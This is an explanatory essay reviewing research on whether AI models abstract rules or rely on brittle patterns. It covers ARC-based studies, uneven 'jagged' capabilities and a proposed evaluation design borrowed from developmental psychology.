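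That share probably overestimates how many failures better vision would fix. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, so if a model misread a picture and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the misreading. Describing a picture can also involve some abstraction, because it requires deciding which cells form an object. Still, the result points in the same direction as the ConceptARC study.

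A network can also do well on ARC without any language. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated the puzzles as images and trained a vision network from scratch on ARC data alone. With test-time training, it scored 60.4% on the first version of ARC, close to the human average. This suggests that the visual format suits the puzzles, but this network, too, may produce a correct grid without having found the right rule.

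Combining pictures and text seems to help a little. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) used pictures to look for the overall pattern and check the answer, and text to state the rule and apply it. This improved on text alone by up to 4.33%.

No format is neutral between people and models. Wang and colleagues point out that people find ARC puzzles much harder as rows of numbers than as pictures. Comparing o3's score on text with people's score on pictures is reasonable if the aim is to see what each can do at its best, since each gets the format that suits it. But only the model then has a chance to use accidental patterns in the digits.

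### Five uses of one rule

Three of the ConceptARC researchers then adapted the Potemkin test to ARC. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, a study from September, reasoned that someone who has really learned a rule can use it in several ways. If the rule is to fill closed green shapes with yellow, a solver should be able to:

- **define** it, by writing a Python program that fills the shapes in any suitable grid
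- **classify** five pairs of grids, saying which follow the rule
- **generate** a new pair that follows it
- **edit** a faulty pair, for example one in which a shape with a gap is yellow inside
- **invert** it, by taking a finished grid and working out what it could have looked like before

The test used 400 public puzzles from the first version of ARC and 50 new ones. Programs checked the answers, and a model had to get all five classifications right to pass the classification part. All the models date from early 2026.

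| Model | Public: ordinary test | Public: all five uses | Public: all five if independent | New: ordinary test | New: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% | 17% | 2% |

On the public puzzles, models scored 25 to 52 points lower when they had to pass all five uses than they did on the ordinary test. The ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Kimi K2.5 by 24 points on the ordinary test, but the two were level on the five uses.

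Part of this drop is arithmetic, because anyone who has to pass five tests has five chances to fail. If success on one use told us nothing about success on another, the share of puzzles passed on all five would be the product of the five separate scores. For GPT-5.4, that is

0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 ≈ 0.34.

This is the independence baseline. Under it, even a solver who passed each use 95% of the time would pass all five only 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 passed all five on 47% of puzzles, which is above its baseline, because some puzzles are easy in every use and others are hard in every use. It could have reached at most 74%, its score on writing the program, which was its weakest use. It fell short because it often failed the other uses on different puzzles from the ones where it failed to write the program.

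The researchers therefore checked whether trying five different uses once each exposes more failures than trying one use five times. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Trying each use once exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for trying a single use five times. Without generation, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures therefore look like general unreliability, which would also show up if the model repeated the same use several times.

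### Contradicting its own program

The models wrote their rules as programs, so Beger and colleagues could check whether a model's other answers agreed with its program. When the program was correct but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the public puzzles and 17% on the new ones. The researchers treat this as direct evidence of something like Potemkin understanding.

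But a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so low agreement is almost inevitable. It is more useful to ask how often a model that had written a correct program went wrong elsewhere. These are the error rates from the study's counts, with all five models combined:

| Use | Public puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a pair | 7% | 19% |
| Generate a pair | 16% | 40% |
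| Invert the rule | 10% | 30% |

The contradictions were real, and common on new puzzles, although the figures for generating and inverting on those puzzles come from only 128 answers each. The model also answered each question in a new conversation, where it couldn't see its program and had to work out the rule again. Some contradictions may have arisen because it found a different rule the second time, as the repeated ConceptARC runs suggest. A person who had just solved the puzzle would usually remember the rule.

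### How hard is the five-part test?

The new puzzles produced the most striking scores, from 1% to 8%, but the models had already done much worse on them in the ordinary test. The sample is also small. Claude's 8% comes from 50 puzzles tried twice, with a margin of error from about 4% to 15%. Because a model had to pass all five uses, even moderate scores on each would give a very low total.

The researchers mostly used low reasoning effort to save money, although they gave Claude a large thinking budget. Without any thinking, Claude's score on the five uses fell from 38% to 22% on the public puzzles, so more effort might well raise the other models' scores. GPT-6 Astra, which did well on ARC-AGI-3, came out too late for the study.

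Some answers marked wrong may also be defensible, because a few examples can fit several rules. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid contains a grey cell whose position determines the row's colour. An older set of test programs extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. When the researchers tested the models' programs on that broader set of examples, accuracy fell to about 3%. They reasonably left it out of the main scores, since nobody could infer the broader rule from the original grids. But some ambiguity remains in the classification questions, where the model must judge whether a pair fits the designers' rule. A model that answers no may be applying another rule that fits the examples equally well.

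No formal human score exists for any of the five uses. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one team member who hadn't written it could produce the right grid, but they didn't measure how often people could also classify, generate, edit and invert. Most people couldn't write the Python program. The results show that an ordinary ARC score overstates how dependably these models could use a rule, but they can't establish brittleness without human scores for comparison.

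### Ten tests of the same rule

A simpler way to check a rule is to apply it to more grids. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked all of them by hand.

The best model in the study, Qwen3.5-27B (2026), solved 63.5% of the test grids. It got at least one grid right on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. If it had always either known the rule perfectly or not at all, it would have solved all ten on 63.5% of the puzzles. If each grid had been an independent 63.5% chance, it would have solved all ten on about 1%. The real figure lies between these, which suggests that it often had a rule that was partly right, or applied a good rule unreliably. Occasional slips could explain some of the failures,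 since a solver who knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time. The study has no human scores for comparison.

An experiment with a small vision network, like the one Hu and colleagues built, supports the idea that a model can learn a partly right rule. Trained on three examples of each puzzle, the network solved 17.6% of the test grids. With 24 examples, it solved 77.4% of them, and it solved all ten test grids for 58% of the puzzles. Three examples apparently fit too many rules, and the extra examples ruled out most of those rules. People also get only a few examples in ARC, so they must rely more on expectations about which rules are likely.

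These results confirm that one correct grid is weak evidence that a model has the right rule. Mondorf and colleagues used models with downloadable weights so that others could repeat the work. The leading closed models may be more consistent.

The study also compared patterns of activity inside the models after they had read a puzzle's three examples. In Qwen3.5-27B, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to have more similar patterns than two that required different operations. At its strongest, this held in 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance, and in 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. Shared concepts, such as "inside and outside", had a weaker effect, at 64.5%.

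So the model's internal activity does reflect something abstract, although it is organised more by what happens to the objects than by the concepts people used to design the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues haven't yet shown that the model uses this structure to find its answers. They could test this by changing the internal pattern and seeing whether the answer changes.

### A failed abstraction, or a different one?

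A strange rule can give the right answer, and whether it counts as a failure depends on where it would stop working. Gemini's rule about colour codes breaks as soon as someone numbers the colours differently. The numbering is arbitrary, so the rule is a failure of abstraction even when its answer is right. Claude Sonnet 4 had a subtler rule for finding the bottom shape in a stack. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, presumably because the shapes on top hid parts of the bottom one. The rule worked on the examples and all the test grids, but it would fail on a similar stack in which a shape higher up was full of holes.

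Other rules deserve more credit. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini checked whether a cell touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues cite this as a substitute for containment. But being inside a shape is close to being unable to reach the edge without crossing it, and a mathematician might define it that way. Gemini's rule seems more like a different abstraction than a failure, and it may generalise just as well.

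The "unintended" grade therefore covers both bad shortcuts and reasonable alternatives. For o3 and Gemini, rules with that grade produced the right grid only a little more than half the time, so many of them were probably shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept that unhumanlike patterns can be valuable, for example in the study of proteins, but argue that models still need to grasp human concepts to work with people and explain themselves.

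People take shortcuts too. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) analysed wrong answers to ARC puzzles from more than 1,000 people and two open reasoning models. They started with a program for the correct rule and had a language model change a few lines to try to make it produce the solver's wrong grid. This worked for about half of people's errors and 51% to 63% of the models'.

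In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the odd shape red and the others blue. The most common human mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Models made similar mistakes. Both people and models tended to use rules that were too simple, and weaker models simplified more. GPT-OSS-120B also used simpler rules when it had less time to reason.

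The researchers also trained classifiers on the programs to tell human errors from model errors. The classifiers could usually distinguish people's errors from those of the less accurate models, but they did little better than chance with models that were more accurate than people. This counts against the idea that models misunderstand things in ways no person would, at least for the errors the method could explain.

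The resemblance has limits, because the puzzles that were hard for people were often not the ones that were hard for models. The correlation in difficulty between people and models was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models were much more similar to one another. A model may therefore fail a puzzle that nearly everyone can solve, even if its mistake looks like one a person could have made.

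## How can a model solve open research problems and fail easy questions?

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for the uneven abilities of AI models. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) reports his observation that models do some things extremely well by human standards and fail catastrophically at others, and that it isn't always obvious which. He wrote that many human abilities, by contrast, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Mitchell draws the same contrast between AI and people in The Yale Review.

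In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for an algorithm that computer scientists had sought for decades, but in the same month it scored below chance when choosing between research proposals.

### The cost of multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers. The textbook way to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81, and researchers have since tried to find the lowest possible power, which they call ω. It can't be less than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that researchers had lowered the best known power to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many expected the true value to be 2.

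In autumn 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. For tables with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, the textbook method takes a trillion steps, the best method of 2024 about three billion, and the new one a billion. If ω were 2, the number of steps would be 100 million.

The proof came in two halves. In October, OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4. Several researchers then proved the result in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, offered an explicit version. The November half shows that no method can do better, including methods that nobody has invented yet. In outline, it runs like this:

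1. Suppose some algorithm beats 9/4.
2. One could then use it to shrink a certain kind of network, which checks whether all the words in a list are different.
3. Repeating the trick would make these networks cheaper and cheaper.
4. But a separate argument shows that their cost can't fall below a certain limit.
5. So no such algorithm exists.

The proof checker Lean accepts the result. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reported on 5 December that an independent rebuild of the Lean proof passed two separate checking programs.

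The November half surprised specialists more. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the work is at least a fixed multiple of n², such as 2.5n², which leaves ω = 2 possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had never expected a proof that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). He had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2. A model that favoured the most likely statement in its training text, as GPT-4 did with ciphers in 2023, would have given the wrong answer.

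The proof also contained a result that OpenAI hadn't announced. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found it while reading the paper. One step of the proof shows that a circuit that checks a list of n items for duplicates needs at least n(log n)^a logic gates, for some positive a. For general circuits and comparable problems, researchers since the early 1970s had only proved bounds that grow in proportion to n.

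The length of the proof is evidence against LeCun's argument about compounding errors. If its 111 pages take 50,000 tokens, one irrecoverable error per 10,000 tokens would leave less than a 1% chance of a correct paper. The system must have made far fewer errors or caught them along the way.

### A cheaper network and 50 calculations

Suppose a cable between towns A and B costs 3, one between B and C costs 4, and one between A and C costs 6. The cheapest way to connect all three towns is to build the first two cables, for a total of 7. Computer scientists call this set of links a minimum spanning tree, and they want to find it quickly in networks with millions of links.

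No method can be faster than linear time (time proportional to the size of the network), because just reading the list of links takes that long. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best earlier method without random choices was slower than this by a factor that grows extremely slowly and stays below five for any network that could exist. Another method reached linear time, but it relied on random choices. Whether an algorithm could reach linear time without them had been an open question for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

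Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) settled the question in November, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort settings), and that they checked, simplified and clarified the work. The practical gain is tiny because the old method was already so close to linear time, but specialists had failed for decades to find the ideas that closed the gap.

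In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra and colleagues, tested AI agents on unpublished research-level calculations. The agents could use the tools a physicist would have, and a program checked their final answers. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The researchers first marked several of the model's answers wrong, but these turned out to be right because the human solutions contained errors. Twenty months earlier, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), by Chung, Gao and colleagues, had found that models left most research-level problems unsolved.

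The models can't have memorised these answers, which either didn't exist yet or, in the case of the physics problems, had never been published. Contamination could explain some of GPT-4's programming scores, but it can't explain any of these results. The models may still have combined methods from their training data in new ways, which is a real form of generalisation and how human mathematicians mostly work.

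At least one proof seems to go further. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she said that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" in place of the ones specialists had been using. She also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help.

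### Walking to the car wash

In early 2026, people asked chatbots whether they should walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away to get their car washed. The chatbots often advised them to walk. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* reports that one chatbot said starting the car and finding a spot would take longer than walking. Metz reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they also told him to walk.

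The mistake resembles ChatGPT's early answer about steel and feathers. "Walk" would have been right if the question had been about a café 100 feet away. The models seem to have given the usual answer to a question that differed in one important way, which most people would notice at once.

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said that the models that made this mistake were typically smaller or had "thinking" switched off, and that a model was more likely to answer correctly if it could use more tokens on the problem. This suggests that many of them had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it in a quick reply. Neither article gives success rates for particular models, so these examples show that the mistake was easy to produce, but not how common it was.

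IBM also describes a question about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. The answer is to turn it over. ChatGPT called it a novelty cup, and when the questioner turned it the right way up on camera, ChatGPT replied that it must be reversible.

Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says that neither question works as a test any more, because people discussed both on Reddit and models have since learned the answers. If so, a current model's success on the car-wash question is weak evidence that it would handle a new question of the same kind. Similarly, GPT-5.5 correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" but missed one in "cranberry".

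### Which research proposal is better?

TASTE, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, tests a skill that matters in research, and it is harder to dismiss as a trick than the car-wash question. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to choose the one in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

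Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually agree with the experts between 40% and 60% of the time. The best model's score was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score a little below 50% wouldn't mean a model's judgement was worse than random. The human estimate also shows that research taste is partly a matter of opinion, because people disagreed with the labels on almost one pair in four. Still, newer models showed no sign of improving on this test during the months when AI was solving famous open problems.

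### Practice where answers can be checked

Metz's article attributes much of the jaggedness to reinforcement learning, which works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. It works less well in creative writing, philosophy and some sciences, where good and bad are hard to define.

If this is right, models should be strongest where a program can check the result, and a weak skill should improve soon after someone finds a way to score it. The results so far fit this explanation well. Lean can check a proof and a physics calculation has a definite answer, but no one has an automatic way to check whether a research proposal is promising. The explanation also predicts that training on many expert comparisons would raise scores on TASTE.

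Practice on problems with clear answers doesn't by itself explain the car-wash failure, because that question has a clear answer too. A developer could easily generate thousands of questions like it, but probably had no reason to before the mistake went viral. Practice also doesn't make the research results less impressive. Models can practise only on problems that someone can score, so their training must have taught them methods that also worked on problems nobody had solved.

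In April, Chollet told Metz that AI has "a lot of different skills" but not general intelligence. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since jumped, and practice on similar games may explain only part of the jump.

### Many attempts, one success

A computer can also make up for unreliable ideas by trying a great many of them. Suppose a model's attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of being right. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

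1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%.

A proof checker can pick out a correct proof from thousands of failed attempts. Without the checker, that proof would be lost among the failures. Someone who asks a chatbot about a car wash usually gets one answer, with no checker to test it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an explanation of this kind in August 2026, after an earlier set of OpenAI results (*Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*). He wondered whether the company's real advance was finding which open problems suited a search with automatic checking. His evidence was that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours using a model that was already public. Marcus also complained that OpenAI had given readers "a numerator without a denominator", because it hadn't listed the problems its system failed to solve.

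If search explains most of the success, each published proof should have many failures behind it, and results should get much worse when the model has only a few attempts. The physics test is evidence against this because its results include failures as well as successes. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems, and $3 doesn't pay for thousands of long attempts at each one.

Search also needs good ideas. Suppose a proof depends on 20 decisions, with ten options for each and no feedback until the end. Blind guessing would take around 10^20 attempts. A model that makes each decision correctly half the time would need about a million, and one that is right nine times in ten would need about eight. A large search can therefore make a model that is moderately good at mathematics very productive, but it can't do much for a bad one. When failed attempts aren't reported, it is hard to judge how reliable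 a system is, but this doesn't affect whether a correct proof is new.

### What the question leaves out

Defenders of the models said the car-wash question was unclear. Danilevsky likewise thinks such puzzles test whether a model can work out what the user wants, a skill people learn from experience. A mathematical problem, by contrast, comes with definitions that state everything a solver may assume.

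If this explanation is right, models should do well once they are given the missing information, for example that the car has to be at the car wash. They should also struggle with other tasks that depend on shared assumptions, perhaps including TASTE, since experts rarely write down everything that makes a proposal promising.

But the question leaves out less than its defenders suggest. In IBM's version, you have to wash your car, and Weeraman told the chatbots that he needed to take his car to the shop, so the purpose was clear in both cases. The models only had to infer that the car must make the trip, but they based their answers on the short distance. In the kiwi problem from 2024, models made the opposite mistake and used an irrelevant fact. Both mistakes come from misjudging which facts matter, so missing information is only part of the explanation.

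### New answers and new kinds of task

A famous open problem may be more familiar to a model than it sounds. Nobody knew the answer to the matrix problem, but mathematicians had stated it precisely, written about it for more than 50 years and agreed on what would count as a proof. Marcus cites a July lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who distinguished between solving open problems and building theory, which requires deciding which concepts and questions are worth having. On this view, models should do best at finding new answers in well-documented fields and worse when the kind of task is new or when they must choose the question themselves.

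The duplicate-checking result is a small piece of evidence for this. The AI-generated paper proved an important theorem and used it as a step towards something else, without presenting it as a discovery. Zamir says it's unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed its importance either, so people can miss such things too.

The physics benchmark *PHYRD* (October 2026) offers a more direct test. It has 63 problems in which a model must derive published results and 43 in which it must work out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. If success depends on familiarity, models should do clearly worse on the second set than on equally difficult problems in the first. *PHYRD* reports that the remaining failures involve theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra.

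The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 count against a strong version of this explanation, because the benchmark's designers tried to make every game unlike the others. The new code in the Unique Games proof also counts against it. The car-wash question is hard to explain this way too, because cars and walking are familiar. Hay answers that models can go wrong on a kind of question they haven't seen before, even if they know everything in it. People rarely write down that a car must be present to be washed, which is the sort of unwritten knowledge LeCun and Browning had in mind.

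Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing", and many of the weaknesses people noticed in 2024 have gone. But progress is uneven. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5.

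## What test would tell brittleness from fluid abstraction?

A model can score high on a test by using a shortcut, or low because the questions are in an awkward format. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced both problems in their own tests. Mitchell recommends their methods to AI researchers in *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026) and in an essay, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

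### Looking for the shortcut

One of Mitchell's main examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people. An official study in 1904 concluded that the ability was real. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then changed the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. More sums of the usual kind would never have exposed the shortcut. The equivalent test for a language model is a question on which the suspected shortcut and the real rule give different answers, as with the chicken, the egg and the chicken coop.

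Mitchell's other main example begins with a 2007 study in which infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants showed no preference. The first team replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows had obscured the climber's goal. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

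Mitchell complains that AI researchers seldom challenge and repeat one another's experiments in this way. The study comparing children and models on letter strings deserves to be challenged and repeated, because it used five puzzles per alphabet and four models from 2024.

### What the puzzles need

Researchers should write the puzzles after the models' training data ends and keep them private until the test is over. But a new puzzle can still have a familiar structure. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) points out that a chess position nobody has written about may resemble well-known ones so closely that familiar rules of thumb still work. The study therefore varies how familiar the positions are, and its strictest test uses positions that share as little structure as possible with ordinary play. A test of abstraction likewise needs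 to present the same rule in several forms, from familiar to unfamiliar, and researchers have to decide how unfamiliar each form is before they see any answers.

The test also needs to check that the solver knows the parts of each puzzle, and to examine each rule in several ways, as PotARCin does. Each model needs more than one run. In that study, GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 of the 400 public puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) put each of its 42 questions to people and models three times and scored stability separately from accuracy, so three wrong answers counted as stable, just like three right ones. A solver that is always wrong on one kind of puzzle may have the wrong rule, while one that is right two times in three may have the right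 rule but apply it unreliably.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that the kind of failure matters as well as the rate. They asked three leading models of late 2025 for a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but the chess positions were usually invalid. A novice programmer might struggle with the board but would check that the puzzles worked. When the researchers gave the programming agent Claude Code feedback, it kept using the same approach, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions.

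A good test should therefore include feedback and an unannounced rule change, to measure how quickly a solver changes its approach. Few benchmarks do this. Mineault and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the 37 benchmarks that developers reported for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They found that the benchmarks neglected abilities like cognitive flexibility and social reasoning, with only two clear exceptions, ARC-AGI-2 and a customer-service test. The exact count is uncertain because a model did the sorting.

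### Abilities that a test can hide

Infants drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but Firestone (2020) notes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the infants looked longer at the floating ones, apparently because they had expected them to fall.

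Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone argues that a difference that remains after a fair test like this is more likely to be deep.

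Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each ability in two ways. For digit matrices, they either had the model write the missing digits or compared the probabilities it gave to a set of possible answers. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was better or compared the probabilities it gave to the sentences themselves. The more demanding method generally gave lower scores, and on three of the four abilities it lowered smaller models' scores significantly more than larger models'. Extra demands similarly affect younger children more than older ones.

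Extra demands are separate from the difficulty of the skill being tested. For example, putting a sum in a story adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than those Hu and Frank tested, so simple demands like the ones they used may affect newer models less.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two other reasons a model may fail a test despite having the ability being tested. It may have too little room to compute, like a student who has to solve a problem without pencil and paper. Or a second process may interfere, as when memorised answers disrupt a general method that a network has learned for a kind of arithmetic. They also cite a comparison on nested sentences in which people beat the models, but only the people had received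 instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Someone determined to defend a model could explain away any failure in this way. To guard against that, researchers can test the suspected obstacle alone and then remove it. If a model counts reliably along a new alphabet and still fails the puzzles, trouble with counting doesn't explain the failure.

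### Thinking time, memory and tools

People and models never work under identical conditions, but some conditions are closer than others:

| Resource | What people usually have | Closest match for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | As long as they like | Room to write out its reasoning |
| Memory | What they remember of earlier puzzles | A full record of earlier questions, answers and reasoning |
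| Tools | Fingers, pencil and paper | Written notes, but no code |
| Format | Drawings | Text, pictures or both |

A test can also place people under restrictions similar to the model's. Image-recognition networks that could only choose from a fixed list of labels once labelled a meaningless pattern of bars a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar choice, such as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

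Reasoning effort, access to Python and the format of the input interact, so results from a single setting can't represent a model. When ConceptARC grids were written as numbers, Beger and colleagues found that o3 scored 68.3% with low reasoning effort and 77.1% with medium effort. Adding access to Python at medium effort made little difference (75.6%), although it helped a great deal when the grids were shown as pictures.

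A model that is allowed to write programs has an advantage over a child with a pencil, so researchers should report results with and without code. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) also recommends trying several wordings, reporting how often a model used its tools and when it ran into a limit, and giving the model the tools' results directly. If the model then succeeds, its difficulty was in obtaining the information. Researchers should take the same care with memory, as the dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 harness showed.

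### A test with invented signs

Here is how such a test could work. Researchers invent 12 signs and put them in order. Each sign has a drawing and a made-up name:

`tob mig zep lur vak hin dof sey pum gax rel wub`

They then write the same puzzles at three distances from the ordinary alphabet. In this one, the second item moves two places forward:

| Distance | Setting | Examples | Question | Answer |
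|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary letters | b c → b e, h i → h k | m n → ? | m p |
| Near | New signs in a row, like an alphabet | tob mig → tob lur, vak hin → vak sey | pum gax → ? | pum wub |
| Far | Villages along a river, where a boat makes two stops | mig, zep → mig, vak; hin, dof → hin, pum | lur, vak → ? | lur, dof |

The second example rules out the literal answer, which complicated the earlier letter-string studies. The rule "change the last letter to e" fits the first example but not the second.

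The list stays in view throughout. Each person and each run of a model gets the signs in a different random order, so a leaked answer sheet would be useless, and the effect of any order a model associates with the names should average out. In all three settings a wizard makes the changes, because a story about cause and effect can greatly improve young children's answers.

The procedure would be:

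1. Eight-year-olds, adults and models work on six rules in each setting. For each rule, they complete a change, pick out a false example and undo a change. That makes 18 puzzles per setting, with one session for each setting. Half the puzzles come with drawings and half with names.
2. The order of the sessions varies, so that practice doesn't always favour the same setting.
3. After the puzzles, everyone has to say which sign comes one or two places before or after another. This check comes last because it could give away what matters in the puzzles.
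4. The wizard then switches to a new rule without warning. Solvers learn after each answer whether it was right, and researchers count how many tries they need to get three right in a row.
5. Each model takes the whole test in four conditions: with and without written reasoning, and with and without code. An extra group of adults has only a few seconds per puzzle, to match a model that must answer at once.
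6. In a final set of puzzles, the signs have numbers from 1 to 12 beneath them. This removes most of the counting without giving away the rule.

Researchers would need to try the puzzles on other adults and children beforehand. If everyone found the boat puzzles much harder, those puzzles would measure difficulty as well as distance.

### What each explanation predicts

| Measurement | Brittle pattern use | Fluid abstraction | Format problem |
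|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as distance grows | Falls much more than people's | Falls no more than people's | Low in one format, normal in the other |
| Check on the order of signs | Good, but the puzzles still go wrong | Good | Poor in the bad format |
| Three uses of a rule | Often passes one and fails another | Mostly passes or fails them together | Fails where it has to read or write the bad format |
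| Typical errors | Habits from the ordinary alphabet | Occasional slips, similar at every distance | Right rule, wrong sign |
| Numbers under the signs | Help little | Make little difference | Remove most errors, if counting was the trouble |
| After a change of rule | Keeps using the old one | Switches about as fast as people | Switches, but still makes reading or counting errors |

A model might have a format problem with drawings and also be brittle with text, so the test has to compare the predictions within each format.

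The deciding number is the interaction of group and distance, which is how much more the model loses than people do between the ordinary letters and the far setting:

interaction = (model's far score − model's familiar score) − (people's far score − people's familiar score).

In the study by Stevenson and colleagues, GPT-4o's score fell from 85% with Latin letters to 48% with symbols, while children's rose from 62% to 67%. The interaction, which is GPT-4o's change minus the children's, is −37 − 5 = −42 points. The spread of the scores suggests a margin of error of about 13 points, but that applies only to the study's five puzzles.

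Percentage points can mislead near the top of the scale. A fall from 98% to 93% more than triples the errors, while a fall from 55% to 50% barely changes them. A better analysis uses the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

log odds = a + b · model + c · far + d · (model × far).

Here "model" is 1 for a model and 0 for a person, "far" is 1 for the far setting and 0 for the ordinary letters, and d is the interaction. For GPT-4o and the children, d is about −2.0, so the symbols cut GPT-4o's odds to about an eighth of what they would have been if they had changed by the same factor as the children's. Hu and Frank used a model of this form to test whether extra demands hurt smaller models more. They also let the effects vary between model families, and researchers could let them vary here between individual children and between the six rules.

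Separate interactions with children and adults would show whether a model resembles one group more than the other. The conditions then help explain any gap:

- If it disappears when the model can write out its reasoning, the model had the ability but needed room to use it.
- If it disappears only with code or numbered signs, counting was probably the obstacle.
- If it remains in every condition and both formats, while the model passes the check on order, brittleness is the best explanation.

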